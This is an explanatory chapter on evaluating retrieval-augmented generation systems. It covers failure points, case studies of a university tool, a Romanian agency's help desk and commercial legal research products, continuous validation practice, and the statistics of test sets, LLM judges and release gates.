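Even careful testing of prompts on generated questions may not tell a team what customers will ask. After building three RAG systems at Deakin University in Australia, Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues concluded in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (2024) that validation is "only feasible during operation".

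### Three systems and seven failure points

The first of the three, Cognitive Reviewer, helps PhD students with literature reviews. A student uploads papers, and the system ranks them and answers questions about them. It indexes the papers on upload, so the developers never see them beforehand. AI Tutor answers students' questions about a course from its PDFs, web pages and video transcripts. Its pilot, in a course with 200 students, began in October 2023.

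The third system, which had no users, answered 1,000 BioASQ questions, and an automatic evaluator compared its answers with the experts' answers. The researchers then read every answer the evaluator had marked wrong, along with 40 other problem cases. They found the evaluator harsher than the human reviewers, but the reviewers weren't biomedical experts, so the evaluator may sometimes have been right when they disagreed.

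From this work, Barnett and colleagues drew up a list of seven failure points. The examples here apply them to the shop:

| Failure point | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing content | No page covers gift cards, but the system invents a refund rule for them. |
| Missed the top-ranked documents | The sale exception ranks sixth, and the system keeps five chunks. |
| Not in context | The search finds the sale exception, but the software drops it when shortening the prompt. |
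| Not extracted | The prompt contains the right period among a lot of irrelevant text, and the model misses it. |
| Wrong format | A customer asks for a table of deadlines and gets a paragraph. |
| Incorrect specificity | A customer asks about a laptop and learns that "refund periods vary". |
| Incomplete | Both policy sentences are in the prompt, but the answer leaves out the sale exception. |

The list is useful for coming up with tests, but it doesn't help a team decide which to write first, because the paper doesn't report how often each failure occurred.

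### Is validation possible before release?

Barnett and colleagues reached their conclusion because teams rarely have questions with known answers for their own documents, users enter queries that nobody expected, and the models' performance changes with each new release. In Cognitive Reviewer, users also supply their own documents.

Their own biomedical system is a counterexample to the first reason, since they tested it on 1,000 questions without any users. They also mention generated questions as an alternative to a pilot, and tools for generating such questions have improved a good deal since.

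Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, show how much a team can learn in the laboratory before release. They analysed the answers of eight experimental systems to 317 questions about the EU's data protection law and a national civil code, each with an expert-validated answer. Depending on the system and the body of law, between 8% and 48% of the systems' answers contained at least one claim that was unsupported or contradicted. With GPT-5 as the generator, the rate on data protection questions was 20% with keyword search and 36% with embedding search.

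The exact rates need some caution. Das and colleagues also report a strict rate, which counts only contradicted claims. It should never be higher than the rate for both kinds of fault, but in five of their 16 comparisons it is. For the system with the 8% rate, the strict rate is 17%. They may have checked the claims against different texts for the two rates. Either way, 8% is probably not a safe estimate of how often that system is wrong.

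So the claim is too strong as worded. Before release, a team can find bad designs and measure how well the system handles the questions the team already has. It can't measure the effect of changes that haven't happened yet, or performance on a mix of questions it can only guess at. The Warsaw students' short questions show how wrong that guess can be. The original claim is close to right for a system like Cognitive Reviewer, where every user supplies a new collection.

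### A government help desk

*RAGAL* (Mușetoiu, 2026) describes an assistant for the technical support team of a Romanian agency that funds rural development. It answers questions about procedures, finds similar past problems and drafts scripts to correct database records. A technician has to review and run the scripts, because the assistant isn't allowed to change anything. The index contains 24,914 chunks, nearly all of them from 15,073 resolved support tickets.

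None of this material may leave the building, which ruled out a commercial LLM judge. Mușetoiu instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters, on the agency's own machine to compare the assistant's answers with how staff had resolved each ticket. The model was far too slow for conversation but could produce a verdict about every nine minutes, so the evaluation ran over a weekend.

The judge's first verdicts gave a hallucination rate of 60%. A human check of 20 verdicts found that the fault was in the rubric, the judge's marking instructions. The rubric compared the assistant's answer with what the technician had done. If the technician had run a correction, the judge penalised the assistant for only proposing one, although the assistant's job was only to propose corrections. A stronger judge would probably have made the same mistake, because the instructions caused it.

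Mușetoiu corrected the rubric and started again. The false flags disappeared, but the judge now gave the middle grade for agreement too often and reported a gap in the document collection for every ticket. A human audit found that about 76% of the first 21 new verdicts were sound, though with so few verdicts the true share could be anywhere from about 55% to 90%. In one glaring error, the judge had failed the assistant's answer under both rubrics even though it reproduced the real resolution almost word for word.

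The full run produced 151 verdicts, and people eventually audited 45 of them. They concentrated on the highest and lowest grades, where the judge was least reliable, and overturned its verdicts on three of five tickets it had scored as complete disagreements. Mușetoiu's working rule is to use average scores to decide where to look, and never to change the documents because of a single unchecked verdict. This is sensible, though an average can also mislead if the judge scores one type of ticket more harshly than another.

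The judge rated 96% of the assistant's answers to tickets as at least partly agreeing with the real resolution. This is weak evidence of how well the assistant handles new problems, because the test tickets were still in the index, whereas a new ticket has no stored solution to find. For 95% of the sample, the assistant's top three sources included the ticket being asked about, often with its solution.

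The same overlap affects the main improvement from the exercise. Chunking had often separated a correction script from the description of the problem it solved, so the team changed the system to put the whole ticket in the prompt. On 27 tickets with scripts, the share of key database names that appeared in the answers rose from 46% to 83%, but the judge's scores didn't change significantly. Mușetoiu reasonably trusts the exact count of names over the judge. But if the search had retrieved the test ticket itself, the change gave the model the solution to copy. To estimate the benefit for new tickets, the team would need to remove each test ticket from the index first.

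### What two real incidents revealed

The agency also had a fixed set of 21 test questions, with 27 automatic checks on the results. Late in the pilot, the team replayed two incidents from the live queue and found three defects that this set had missed.

One was a default setting in the software running the model, which limited prompts to about 4,000 tokens and cut the beginning off longer ones without reporting an error. This removed the assistant's rules and the best-ranked documents. For weeks, Mușetoiu had blamed the resulting mistakes on a weak model. This is the third failure point in Barnett and colleagues' list, where the search finds the right text but the model never receives it.

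Another defect involved a complaint almost identical to one that staff had resolved weeks earlier. The embedding search ranked the old ticket first or second, but the wording of the new complaint triggered a rule that favoured manuals. The rule moved eight chunks above the ticket, and the answer left the ticket out. In the other incident, no past script existed for the requested change, so the model adapted one from a different operation and invented the name of the database table.

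The first defect is weak evidence for waiting until release, since a conventional test could have checked that the longest prompt fits the limit. The buried ticket is better evidence, because finding it in advance required a question that matched an old complaint and also sounded like the manuals, and nobody had thought of that combination.

After the repairs, the assistant passed 48 out of 48 checks, compared with 20 out of 27 earlier in the pilot. The improvement is smaller than these scores suggest, because 21 of the 48 checks come from applying one new test to every question: whether the answer avoids revealing anyone's full name. The team had also used these questions to guide its repairs, so the perfect score means only that the known faults are gone.

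### An audit of commercial legal tools

Both of those reports come from people who built the systems, whereas Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested products from outside. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two dominant companies in American legal research, were advertising RAG as a way to avoid or nearly eliminate hallucinations, but neither had published evidence. The researchers, mostly from Stanford University, wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test so that they couldn't choose questions based on the results.

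The questions included bar exam problems, recent changes in the law, simple facts about cases, and requests based on a false premise. One false-premise request was for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have fallen on solar panels. The team typed each question into the products by hand and had people with legal training grade the answers.

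They first graded correctness. An answer was incorrect if it contained any false information, and a refusal was neither correct nor incorrect. They then graded only the correct answers for groundedness. Suppose a tool is asked whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage and correctly answers yes. The answer is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right. It is misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning, and ungrounded if it cites nothing.

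Magesh and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded. Refusals and ungrounded answers count as incomplete.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | Over 1 in 6 |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions when it answered without any documents, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), a review of such studies. Retrieval therefore seems to have helped, but the products were far from hallucination-free.

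The rates also depend on how often a tool gives a full answer. Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI have similar rates in the last column, but Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions, and more than four in ten of its remaining answers contained a hallucination. Answer length also affects the rates, because a single false statement was enough to fail an answer of any length. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219.

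"Groundedness" has a stricter meaning here than in most RAG metrics, because the cited source must also be the law that applies. In one answer, Lexis+ AI described *Arturo D.* as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that had overturned it. If the retrieved passage only summarised the older ruling, that answer could get a perfect score on a faithfulness metric, even though a lawyer who relied on it could lose their case.

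This grading takes judgement, so a fourth evaluator independently regraded 48 of the answers. The two sets of grades agreed on 85%, with a kappa of 0.77. This agreement is higher than most between people and LLM judges on other RAG tasks.

A preprint of the study, *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), also compares the likely causes of hallucinations. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's, so the two companies would need to fix different things. These shares are approximate because the researchers could see which documents each tool had retrieved but not which passages reached the model.

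The questions were deliberately difficult, and Magesh and colleagues don't present their rates as estimates for everyday legal work. The results also predate changes to the products. The team tested Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4 between 22 March and 22 April 2024, and Westlaw between 23 and 27 May 2024. The journal published the article a year later.

### Newer tests of legal tools

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested newer products from the same two companies on a different task, identifying which US states have a particular rule about unemployment insurance. On 1,647 yes-or-no questions, Lexis+ AI was right 64% of the time and Westlaw AI 58%. Answering yes to everything would have scored 50%. STARA, a research tool developed by a team that included some of the same researchers, scored 83%.

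The reference answers came from a survey that lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend six months compiling. Afane and colleagues checked the 181 cases where STARA had apparently reported a rule that didn't exist, and found that in 135 of them the rule was real and the lawyers had missed it. Correcting the reference answers raised STARA's measured accuracy to 92%.

The commercial tools' errors were checked less thoroughly. On three sample questions, 3 of 8 apparent false positives from Lexis+ AI and 5 of 47 from Westlaw AI were correct. The fair comparison is therefore between 83% and the commercial tools' 64% and 58%, all measured against the uncorrected references. Even expert reference answers can evidently contain many mistakes, and people who review a system's apparent failures are well placed to find them.

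Lexis+ AI also changed 12 of 24 answers when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%. The researchers report no repeated runs of the same query, so nondeterminism may explain some of the changes.

Another test gave more favourable results. In July 2025, the benchmarking company Vals AI compared three smaller legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with ChatGPT. According to LLRX's summary, the legal products were 78–81% accurate, ChatGPT with web search 80%, and human lawyers 69%. The test used 200 questions, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders did not take part. Neither of these newer tests put the 2024 questions to the products that Magesh and colleagues audited, so they can't show whether the rates of 17% to 33% have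 fallen.

### Quality changes after release

A company that calls a hosted model depends on a provider that can change it. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Assurance*, a testing guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, that providers sometimes update hosted models without publishing a list of changes, and that they retire versions within 12 to 18 months. Like Hasan and colleagues, they illustrate the danger with an invented example.

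Actual measurements are harder to find. Magesh and colleagues noticed that the tools' answers, particularly those of Lexis+ AI, changed during their study. They couldn't tell whether the underlying model or LexisNexis's own software had changed, and they didn't measure whether the answers got better or worse.

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on legal AI, cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. This is a good reason to retest after an upgrade, but the comparison didn't measure a RAG system, and none of these sources compares the same RAG system just before and just after a provider's update.

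The evidence for changes in the documents and index is more direct. Swapping one copy of Wikipedia for another changed most of the answers that Lewis and colleagues' system gave about political leaders, and adding documents pushes older ones out of the top results. Mușetoiu's team found that an update can also damage the text. Their software replaced personal names with placeholders before indexing. Two common Romanian words got onto its list of names by mistake, and for eleven days the software removed them from the whole collection, which degraded about 3,000 chunks. Someone noticed the error only because a damaged chunk turned up in a search. Mușetoiu doesn't report how many answers the error affected.

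The team also retrained its embedding model on support tickets. The right ticket then appeared in the top ten results for 85% of test questions, up from 66%. For questions about manuals and procedures, the score fell from 88% to 85%, which the team found only after writing a separate test set for those documents. Mușetoiu considers this the most widely applicable warning in the paper. The warning is sound, but the drop was four questions out of 126 and could be due to chance. Retraining on both kinds of document brought the score back to 88% and kept the gain on tickets.

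The agency ran all its models on its own machines, so no provider could have changed them. Controlling the model version removes one cause of unexpected changes but leaves several others.

### What insiders and outsiders can learn

Developers can see their system's logs and settings, which is how Mușetoiu found the shortened prompts. But they also choose the questions, fix the faults and grade the results, and they have an interest in a good outcome. Magesh and colleagues were independent, but could only guess at causes.

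None of these reports has a control group. Mușetoiu changed the search, the documents, the settings and the prompts during the pilot, so it is unclear how much each change contributed to the improvement. There was also no formal study of the assistant's users. Barnett and colleagues wrote their paper when AI Tutor's pilot had just begun and promised to report its results later.

Published reports may not be representative, because teams whose systems failed badly may prefer not to publish, and so may companies whose evaluation methods give them an advantage. The reports also cover only a few universities, one government agency and a handful of legal products, which is too small a sample to estimate how often RAG systems fail in use. They are much better evidence that a particular kind of failure exists. For example, the agency lost the start of its prompts, which is reason enough for another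 team to check its own.

### How continuous validation works

Continuous validation means testing a system throughout its life instead of only before release, and it starts with versioning. Badagi and colleagues recommend recording, for every answer, the model version and configuration, the prompt version, the retrieved context and the latest test scores for that prompt. A RAG system also needs a version number for its index and a way to restore an earlier one. Mușetoiu's team kept its newly embedded collection beside the old one to compare the two before switching.

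With these records, the team can rerun a fixed set of questions whenever something changes. Badagi and colleagues recommend doing so after every change of model or prompt, and at least once a day in case the provider has changed something without notice. They advise against changing the model and the prompt together, because nobody could then tell which change caused a drop in quality. Their schedule doesn't call for a rerun when the documents change, an odd omission in a guide that covers RAG. The shop should rerun its refund questions whenever it edits the refund page or rebuilds the index.

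It would also help to run the questions on both a frozen copy of the index and the live one. If scores fall on both, the likely cause is the model, the prompt or the software around them. If they fall only on the live index, the documents or the index have probably changed. Answers vary between runs, so a small drop on one day may be due to chance.

Mușetoiu's team automatically blocks a change if, for example, the search returns the wrong type of document, because the search gives the same result every time. Checks on the wording of generated answers only produce a report, since they can fail on one run and pass on the next. This keeps the release process stable, but a real decline in the answers won't stop a release unless someone reads the report.

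A fixed test set can't reveal new kinds of questions, so people also need to review a sample of live conversations. Badagi and colleagues suggest sending a reviewer the low-scoring answers, plus a random sample regardless of score. The random sample matters because an answer based on an outdated refund page can get perfect automatic scores. The sample has to be fairly large to catch rare faults. If 2% of answers are wrong, a reviewer who reads 50 a week will see no wrong answers in about one week out of three (0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36).

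When a reviewer or a customer finds a failure, the team turns it into a test. Badagi and colleagues recommend adding the case to the test set and confirming that the test fails before releasing the fix, because otherwise the test may not detect the failure. The team at the Romanian agency added its check for personal names after someone testing the live assistant got it to reveal a technician's full name. The team now applies the check to every question and blocks any release that fails it.

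Badagi and colleagues offer no measurements showing that teams who follow this routine have fewer failures, and Thoughtworks may well earn money from helping clients set it up. The best evidence for the routine is still the two incidents that the Romanian team replayed.

A test set that grows out of past failures gradually over-represents unusual cases, so a 95% pass rate doesn't mean that 95% of the shop's customers get a good answer from its chatbot. To estimate that share, the shop needs the random sample of live conversations, and it should keep those conversations out of the set it uses for fixing faults.

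## Statistics for release decisions

Suppose the shop draws 200 questions at random from its live conversations and runs them through a new version of the chatbot. Staff find 170 of the answers acceptable, a pass rate of 85%. A different 200 questions would have given a different rate, so the shop needs to know how far 85% could be from the rate for all its customers' questions.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. For pass-or-fail results, the standard error of the pass rate *p* on *n* questions is

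SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

For the shop, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200), or 0.025. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 80% to 90%. If the shop releases only at 85% or above, it still wouldn't know whether the new version qualifies. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many questions.

The formula is unreliable when nearly every test passes. For 30 passes out of 30, it gives a standard error of zero, as if the system could never fail. Commey uses the Wilson interval, which gives 89% to 100% for the same result. Neither interval accounts for wrong verdicts or for test questions that differ from what customers ask.

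### Repeated runs and related questions

If the shop runs each of its 200 questions ten times, it has 2,000 answers, but the ten answers to a question tend to pass or fail together. For example, if the search can never find the right page, the last nine runs add almost no information to the first. Putting *n* = 2,000 into the formula would therefore shrink the margin of error too much, from 5 points to 1.6. Miller recommends averaging the runs of each question, then calculating the standard error from the 200 averages.

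The Adobe study ran 739 questions ten times each and found a hit rate of 61.5%. Treating the 7,390 runs as independent gives a margin of error of 1.1 percentage points, while calculating it from each question's average gives about 3.3. A single run of each question would have given 3.5, so ten times the computing barely improved the estimate of the overall hit rate.

Miller's formula for the variance of the average score explains why:

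Var = (Var(*x*) + E[σ²] / *K*) / *n*,

where *x* is a question's long-run pass rate, σ² is the variance between runs of the same question, E denotes the average over questions, and *K* is the number of runs. More runs shrink only the second term. If the questions' pass rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second run would remove a third of the variance, and no number of runs could remove more than two-thirds. In the Adobe data, where most questions always succeeded or always failed, variation between runs made up at most about a fifth of the total. Repeated runs are still the only way to find unstable questions and estimate every-run reliability.

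Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to make scores more stable. A model might answer one yes-or-no question correctly on 60% of runs and another on 40%. At temperature zero, it would always get the first right and the second wrong. The variation between runs becomes variation between questions, which repeated runs can't average out, and the mean score may also shift. The shop should test at the same temperature it uses for customers.

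Different questions can also be related, for example when several come from one help page or reword each other. Miller adds a term to the standard error for how closely results within such a cluster agree:

SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*)),

where *s̄* is the average score and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions *i* and *j* in the same cluster. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. On another reading test it was only 10% larger. Generated test sets are especially prone to this problem, since a generator often writes many questions from each document.

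### Comparing two versions

Most release decisions compare a new version with the current one. Suppose the current version passes 170 of the 200 questions and the new one passes 180, a gain of 5 points. If the two versions had answered different questions, the margin of error on that gain would be 6.5 points, and the new version could easily be worse. Running both on the same questions gives more information:

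| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Current version passes | 166 | 4 |
| Current version fails | 14 | 16 |

Miller calculates the standard error from the difference between the two versions' scores on each question. Here, both versions pass the 166 easy questions and fail the same 16 hard ones, so the difficulty of those questions cancels out. The margin of error falls to 4.1 points and the interval runs from +0.9 to +9.1, so the gain is probably real.

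The table also gives the shop four questions to read before release, but the shop should rerun them first. If its chatbot were as unstable as Adobe's system, testing the same version twice could change the result on as many as 20 of the 200 questions.

Before running the test, the shop can set the largest drop it would tolerate, say 3 points. It then ships the release if the whole interval lies above −3, holds it if the whole interval lies below −3, and investigates otherwise. If the interval were −5 to +3, the shop would add more questions or look more closely at the answers that changed.

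Small differences need surprisingly large test sets. Miller's formula for the number of questions is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² (ω² + σ_A²/*K*_A + σ_B²/*K*_B) / δ².

Here δ is the difference to detect, ω² is the variance of the true difference between the versions across questions, and the other two terms are the run-to-run variation of versions A and B. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, *z*₁ is 1.96 and *z*₂ is 0.84. With ω² = 1/9 and no variation between runs, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions.

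In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, running each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. That example assumes a lot of run-to-run variation. With variation at roughly Adobe's level, the smallest detectable difference would fall from about 9 points to 7. Even under Miller's assumption, asking 1,980 questions once each would detect a difference of about 4 points with the same number of answers. Whenever a team can get more questions, adding them is better than adding runs, but someone has to write and check them, whereas extra runs need only more computing.

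### Correcting for the judge's errors

So far, people have judged every answer. Now suppose an LLM judge passed the 170 answers. Its sensitivity is the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad answers it fails. If θ is the true share of good answers, the judge passes some good ones and some bad ones:

observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives

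true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. If the judge passes 98% of good answers but fails only 50% of bad ones, an observed pass rate of 85% implies that the true share of good answers is (0.85 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.35 / 0.48, or about 73%. Of 1,000 answers, about 729 would be good and 271 bad, and the judge would pass 714 of the good ones and 136 of the bad ones, for a total of 850.

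The denominator, 0.48, is also the ratio of a change in this judge's pass rate to the change in the true pass rate. If the true pass rate fell by 10 points, the judge's would fall by only 4.8, so a team that tolerates a 5-point drop in the judge's pass rate would release the worse version.

The correction makes the estimate less precise because the shop must also estimate the judge's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that includes this uncertainty. If the shop measured its judge on 50 good answers and 50 bad ones, the corrected rate of 73% would have a margin of error of roughly 15 points. Even if the judge scored an unlimited number of answers, the margin would still be about 10 points. If staff had instead labelled 100 randomly chosen answers without using the judge, the margin would be 9 points.

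Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats human labels alone. By their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be at least 85% accurate when half the answers are good, the most favourable case, and about 91% accurate when 85% of the answers are good. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's preferences between chatbot answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

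They also give an example in which about 200 human labels bring the interval under 10 points. That figure is a poor guide for the shop because the judge in the example passes 30% of all answers and would pass 30% of bad ones, which implies that practically none are good. With the same judge and an observed pass rate of 85%, the interval would be over 15 points wide.

Some teams only need to know whether the failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts that limit into the failure rate the judge would report, then subtracts a safety margin for the uncertainty in both sets of labels. Suppose the shop will accept at most 20% bad answers. If exactly 20% were bad, its lenient judge would fail only 11.6% of answers (0.50 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.80). Allowing for the small samples, the judge would have to fail fewer than about 6.5%, or 13 of the 200, to keep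 the risk of wrongly approving a bad version near 5%. It failed 30, so the version does not pass, even though the uncorrected failure rate of 15% is below the 20% limit.

All of this assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of errors on the labelled answers as on the rest. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting the scores of two versions with one shared set of error rates can make a wrong conclusion worse. On biology questions from a standard benchmark, the model Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Gemma was 12.7 points behind in the judge's raw scores, and the correction widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

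These weren't RAG systems, but a new prompt that makes answers longer or more confident could change a judge's error rates in the same way. The shop should therefore have people label answers from both versions, ideally without telling them which version wrote each answer. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) includes this blinding in its labelling procedure. Its example uses invented data to compare two prompts with a judge that favours long answers, and 15 answers from each prompt are labelled.

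### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses human labels differently. It starts from the human pass rate on a labelled sample and adjusts it with the judge's scores:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other answers − judge's rate on the sample).

In the basic version, λ is 1. Suppose staff pass 73% of 150 answers and the judge passes 86% of them. The judge's pass rate is 13 points too high, so if it passes 85% of 2,000 other answers, the estimate is 72%. A later version, PPI++, sets λ to minimise the variance, which gives a poor judge little weight. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ with separate labels for each model put Gemma ahead, though by about 15 points instead of 4.8.

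The labelled set for PPI has to be representative, because Lee and colleagues show that PPI is biased if the share of good answers in that set differs from the share in the rest. Zeloni and colleagues recommend validation sets enriched with the rarer kind of answer, which suit the Rogan–Gladen formula but would bias PPI.

*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) applies PPI to RAG systems. It takes a team's documents, a few example questions and at least 150 human-labelled answers. A language model generates questions with right and wrong answers from the documents, and ARES uses them to train three small judges, one each for context relevance, faithfulness and answer relevance. The judges score each system's output, and PPI corrects the average scores and adds confidence intervals.

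The main test used nine mock systems per dataset, with true success rates from 70% to 90% in steps of 2.5 points. ARES ranked them slightly better with 300 human labels than an approach that used 150 labelled answers from each system, or 1,350 in all, which is the basis for the claim that ARES needs 78% fewer annotations. The mock systems make this comparison easy for ARES, though. Saad-Falcon and colleagues created the systems' errors by swapping in wrong passages and answers, so the judges were probably about equally accurate on all nine, and one set of labels could be enough for all of them.

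ARES ranked ten working RAG systems, with confidence intervals that averaged 7.4 points wide for context relevance and 6.1 for answer relevance and contained the true value more than 95% of the time. In a separate test on two datasets of answers that people had labelled for faithfulness, its estimates were within 2.5 points of the true share of faithful answers. But ARES used 200 human labels for each dataset, and an estimate from those labels alone would typically have been within about 3 points. ARES judges trained on English questions ranked systems badly when tested on other languages or on computer code.

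von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, measured directly what the extra automatic labels are worth. Their Bayesian model connects three facts about each answer: whether the search found everything needed, whether the system declined to answer, and whether the answer was correct. From these it works out how often the model behaved properly, by answering correctly when the search succeeded and declining when it failed. This can separate systems that look identical on accuracy. On one dataset, three models were right on about 24% of questions, but behaved properly on 16%, 41% and 50%.

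With 200 human-labelled answers, the 95% interval for proper behaviour was 0.094 wide. Adding 5,000 answers labelled by GPT-4o-mini narrowed it only to 0.080, and the average error fell only from 0.0174 to 0.0170. Since an interval's width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, about 75 more human labels would have narrowed it as much as the 5,000 automatic ones did.

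The judge didn't add more because it was too lenient, passing 43% of wrong answers as well as 88% of correct ones. A better judge's labels would be more informative, so the ratio of 5,000 to 75 applies only to this judge and task.

For estimating proper behaviour, having people label whether the search succeeded was more informative than having them label whether the answer was right. If the search failed, the system should have declined to answer, and software can often check whether it did. The shop's staff could therefore learn a lot just by checking whether the retrieved pages contained the refund rule.

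### Protom's release gate

Zeloni and colleagues describe Protom's full procedure for deciding on a release. Each test question ends in one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Not evaluable | No metric produced a result. |
| Block | The answer failed a check that the client has set to block, or one on a fixed list of critical failures. |
| Manual review | The answer failed some other check that counts towards the decision. |
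| Promote | The answer failed no check that counts. |

The critical failures include missing required context, the wrong source or document version, forbidden phrases, leaked personal data or passwords, and output in the wrong format. They block a release even if someone has mistakenly set the check to report failures without blocking. If the judge's output is malformed, the question goes to manual review, because a score of zero would look the same as a terrible answer.

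One blocked question blocks the whole version. If no question can be evaluated, neither can the version. Otherwise, any question that needs review or can't be evaluated sends the version to manual review, and the version is promoted only if every question passes. This requirement is very strict, since a system with a 99% chance of passing each of 200 questions would pass them all only 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). In practice, the gate mostly serves to flag what people should review. Zeloni and colleagues intend it to escalate problems and leave the decision to people.

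Alongside these rules, the gate estimates a pass rate for each category of question. It starts by treating all rates as equally likely, then updates on the results. If 12 of the shop's 15 questions about sale items pass, the 95% interval is 54% to 93%, which is too wide to rely on the observed 80%. The overall rate is a weighted average of the category rates. Clients can set the weights to match real traffic, which matters when a test set contains a larger share of high-risk questions than real traffic does.

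To compare versions, the gate calculates the probability that the new one is worse by more than a set margin, 3 points by default. A probability of 0.8 or more blocks the release, and one from 0.5 up to 0.8 sends it to review. The calculation treats the two runs as independent, although both use the same questions. Zeloni and colleagues call this conservative because it overstates the uncertainty, which favours review and blocking.

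That is only partly right, because greater uncertainty pulls the probability towards 0.5, which makes it harder to block a version with a large drop. Suppose the current version passes 180 of 200 questions, and the new one breaks 15 of those but fixes 4 others. Treating the runs as independent gives a probability of about 0.77, which sends the new version to review. A paired calculation gives about 0.88, which blocks it. Zeloni and colleagues list a paired comparison as future work.

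Until a judge has passed Protom's validation, its scores can trigger a review of a version but can't block the release. Changing the judge model, its instructions or the pass mark cancels the validation.

The evidence that the gate works comes from a simulation of its statistical part. The current version passed 80–90% of questions, depending on the category, and the new version was 5 points worse, unchanged or 5 points better. Zeloni and colleagues simulated 1,000 comparisons for each case. They set the gate to review at a probability of 0.4, and compared it with a simple rule that promotes any version whose observed pass rate is no more than 3 points lower. The table shows how often each promoted the new version:

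| Questions | Worse version, simple rule | Worse version, gate | Unchanged version, simple rule | Unchanged version, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.8% | 33.0% | 59.7% | 51.4% |
| 50 | 38.1% | 34.5% | 67.9% | 60.7% |
| 100 | 38.4% | 29.9% | 76.6% | 70.0% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 22.2% | 82.1% | 76.2% |

Even with 200 questions, the gate promoted more than a fifth of the worse versions and held back nearly a quarter of the unchanged ones, though it promoted over 99% of the improved ones. Rerunning a failed test until it passes weakens the protection further. If the attempts are independent, a worse version's 22% chance of promotion rises to 53% over three tries. The shop should fix the number of runs in advance and count all of them.

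The gate's advantage also seems to come from its stricter setting rather than the Bayesian calculation. With the default threshold of 0.5, it promoted 30–44% of the worse versions, no better than the simple rule. This is expected, because the probability reaches 0.5 when the observed drop is about 3 points, which is the simple rule's limit. With 200 questions, a simple rule with a 2-point limit would probably have matched the stricter gate.

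The simulation didn't include the list of critical failures, which may be the most valuable part of the gate. Protom's client data is confidential, and Zeloni and colleagues report no comparison of real releases with and without the gate. They note that their test of the judges doesn't validate the gate as a whole.

### A prompt change that lowered quality

Commey gives a concrete example of what a regression suite, a fixed set of tests rerun after every change, can catch. The study ran two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on 30 cases each of several tasks. One task was to extract data in a strict format, and another was to answer questions from supplied text with citations. Commey then made the prompts more explicit in ways that sound like general improvements. The table shows how many of the 30 cases passed every check:

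| Prompt | Qwen, extraction | Qwen, RAG | Llama, extraction | Llama, RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 26 | 0 | 19 |
| Generic rules added after the task | 22 | 9 | 2 | 22 |
| Full "improved" system prompt | 30 | 16 | 28 | 16 |

The rules that raised Qwen's extraction score from 4 to 22 also cut its RAG score from 26 to 9, though they seemed to help Llama's RAG answers slightly. With the full prompt, extraction was almost completely fixed for both models but both did worse on RAG, so a team that tested only extraction would have released the prompt without seeing the decline.

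Qwen's fall from 26 to 9 is too large to attribute to the choice of questions, since the Wilson intervals (70–95% and 17–48%) do not overlap. These intervals are probably too narrow because half of the cases were variations generated from templates, but they could be considerably wider without overlapping. Llama's fall from 19 to 16 could easily be due to chance.

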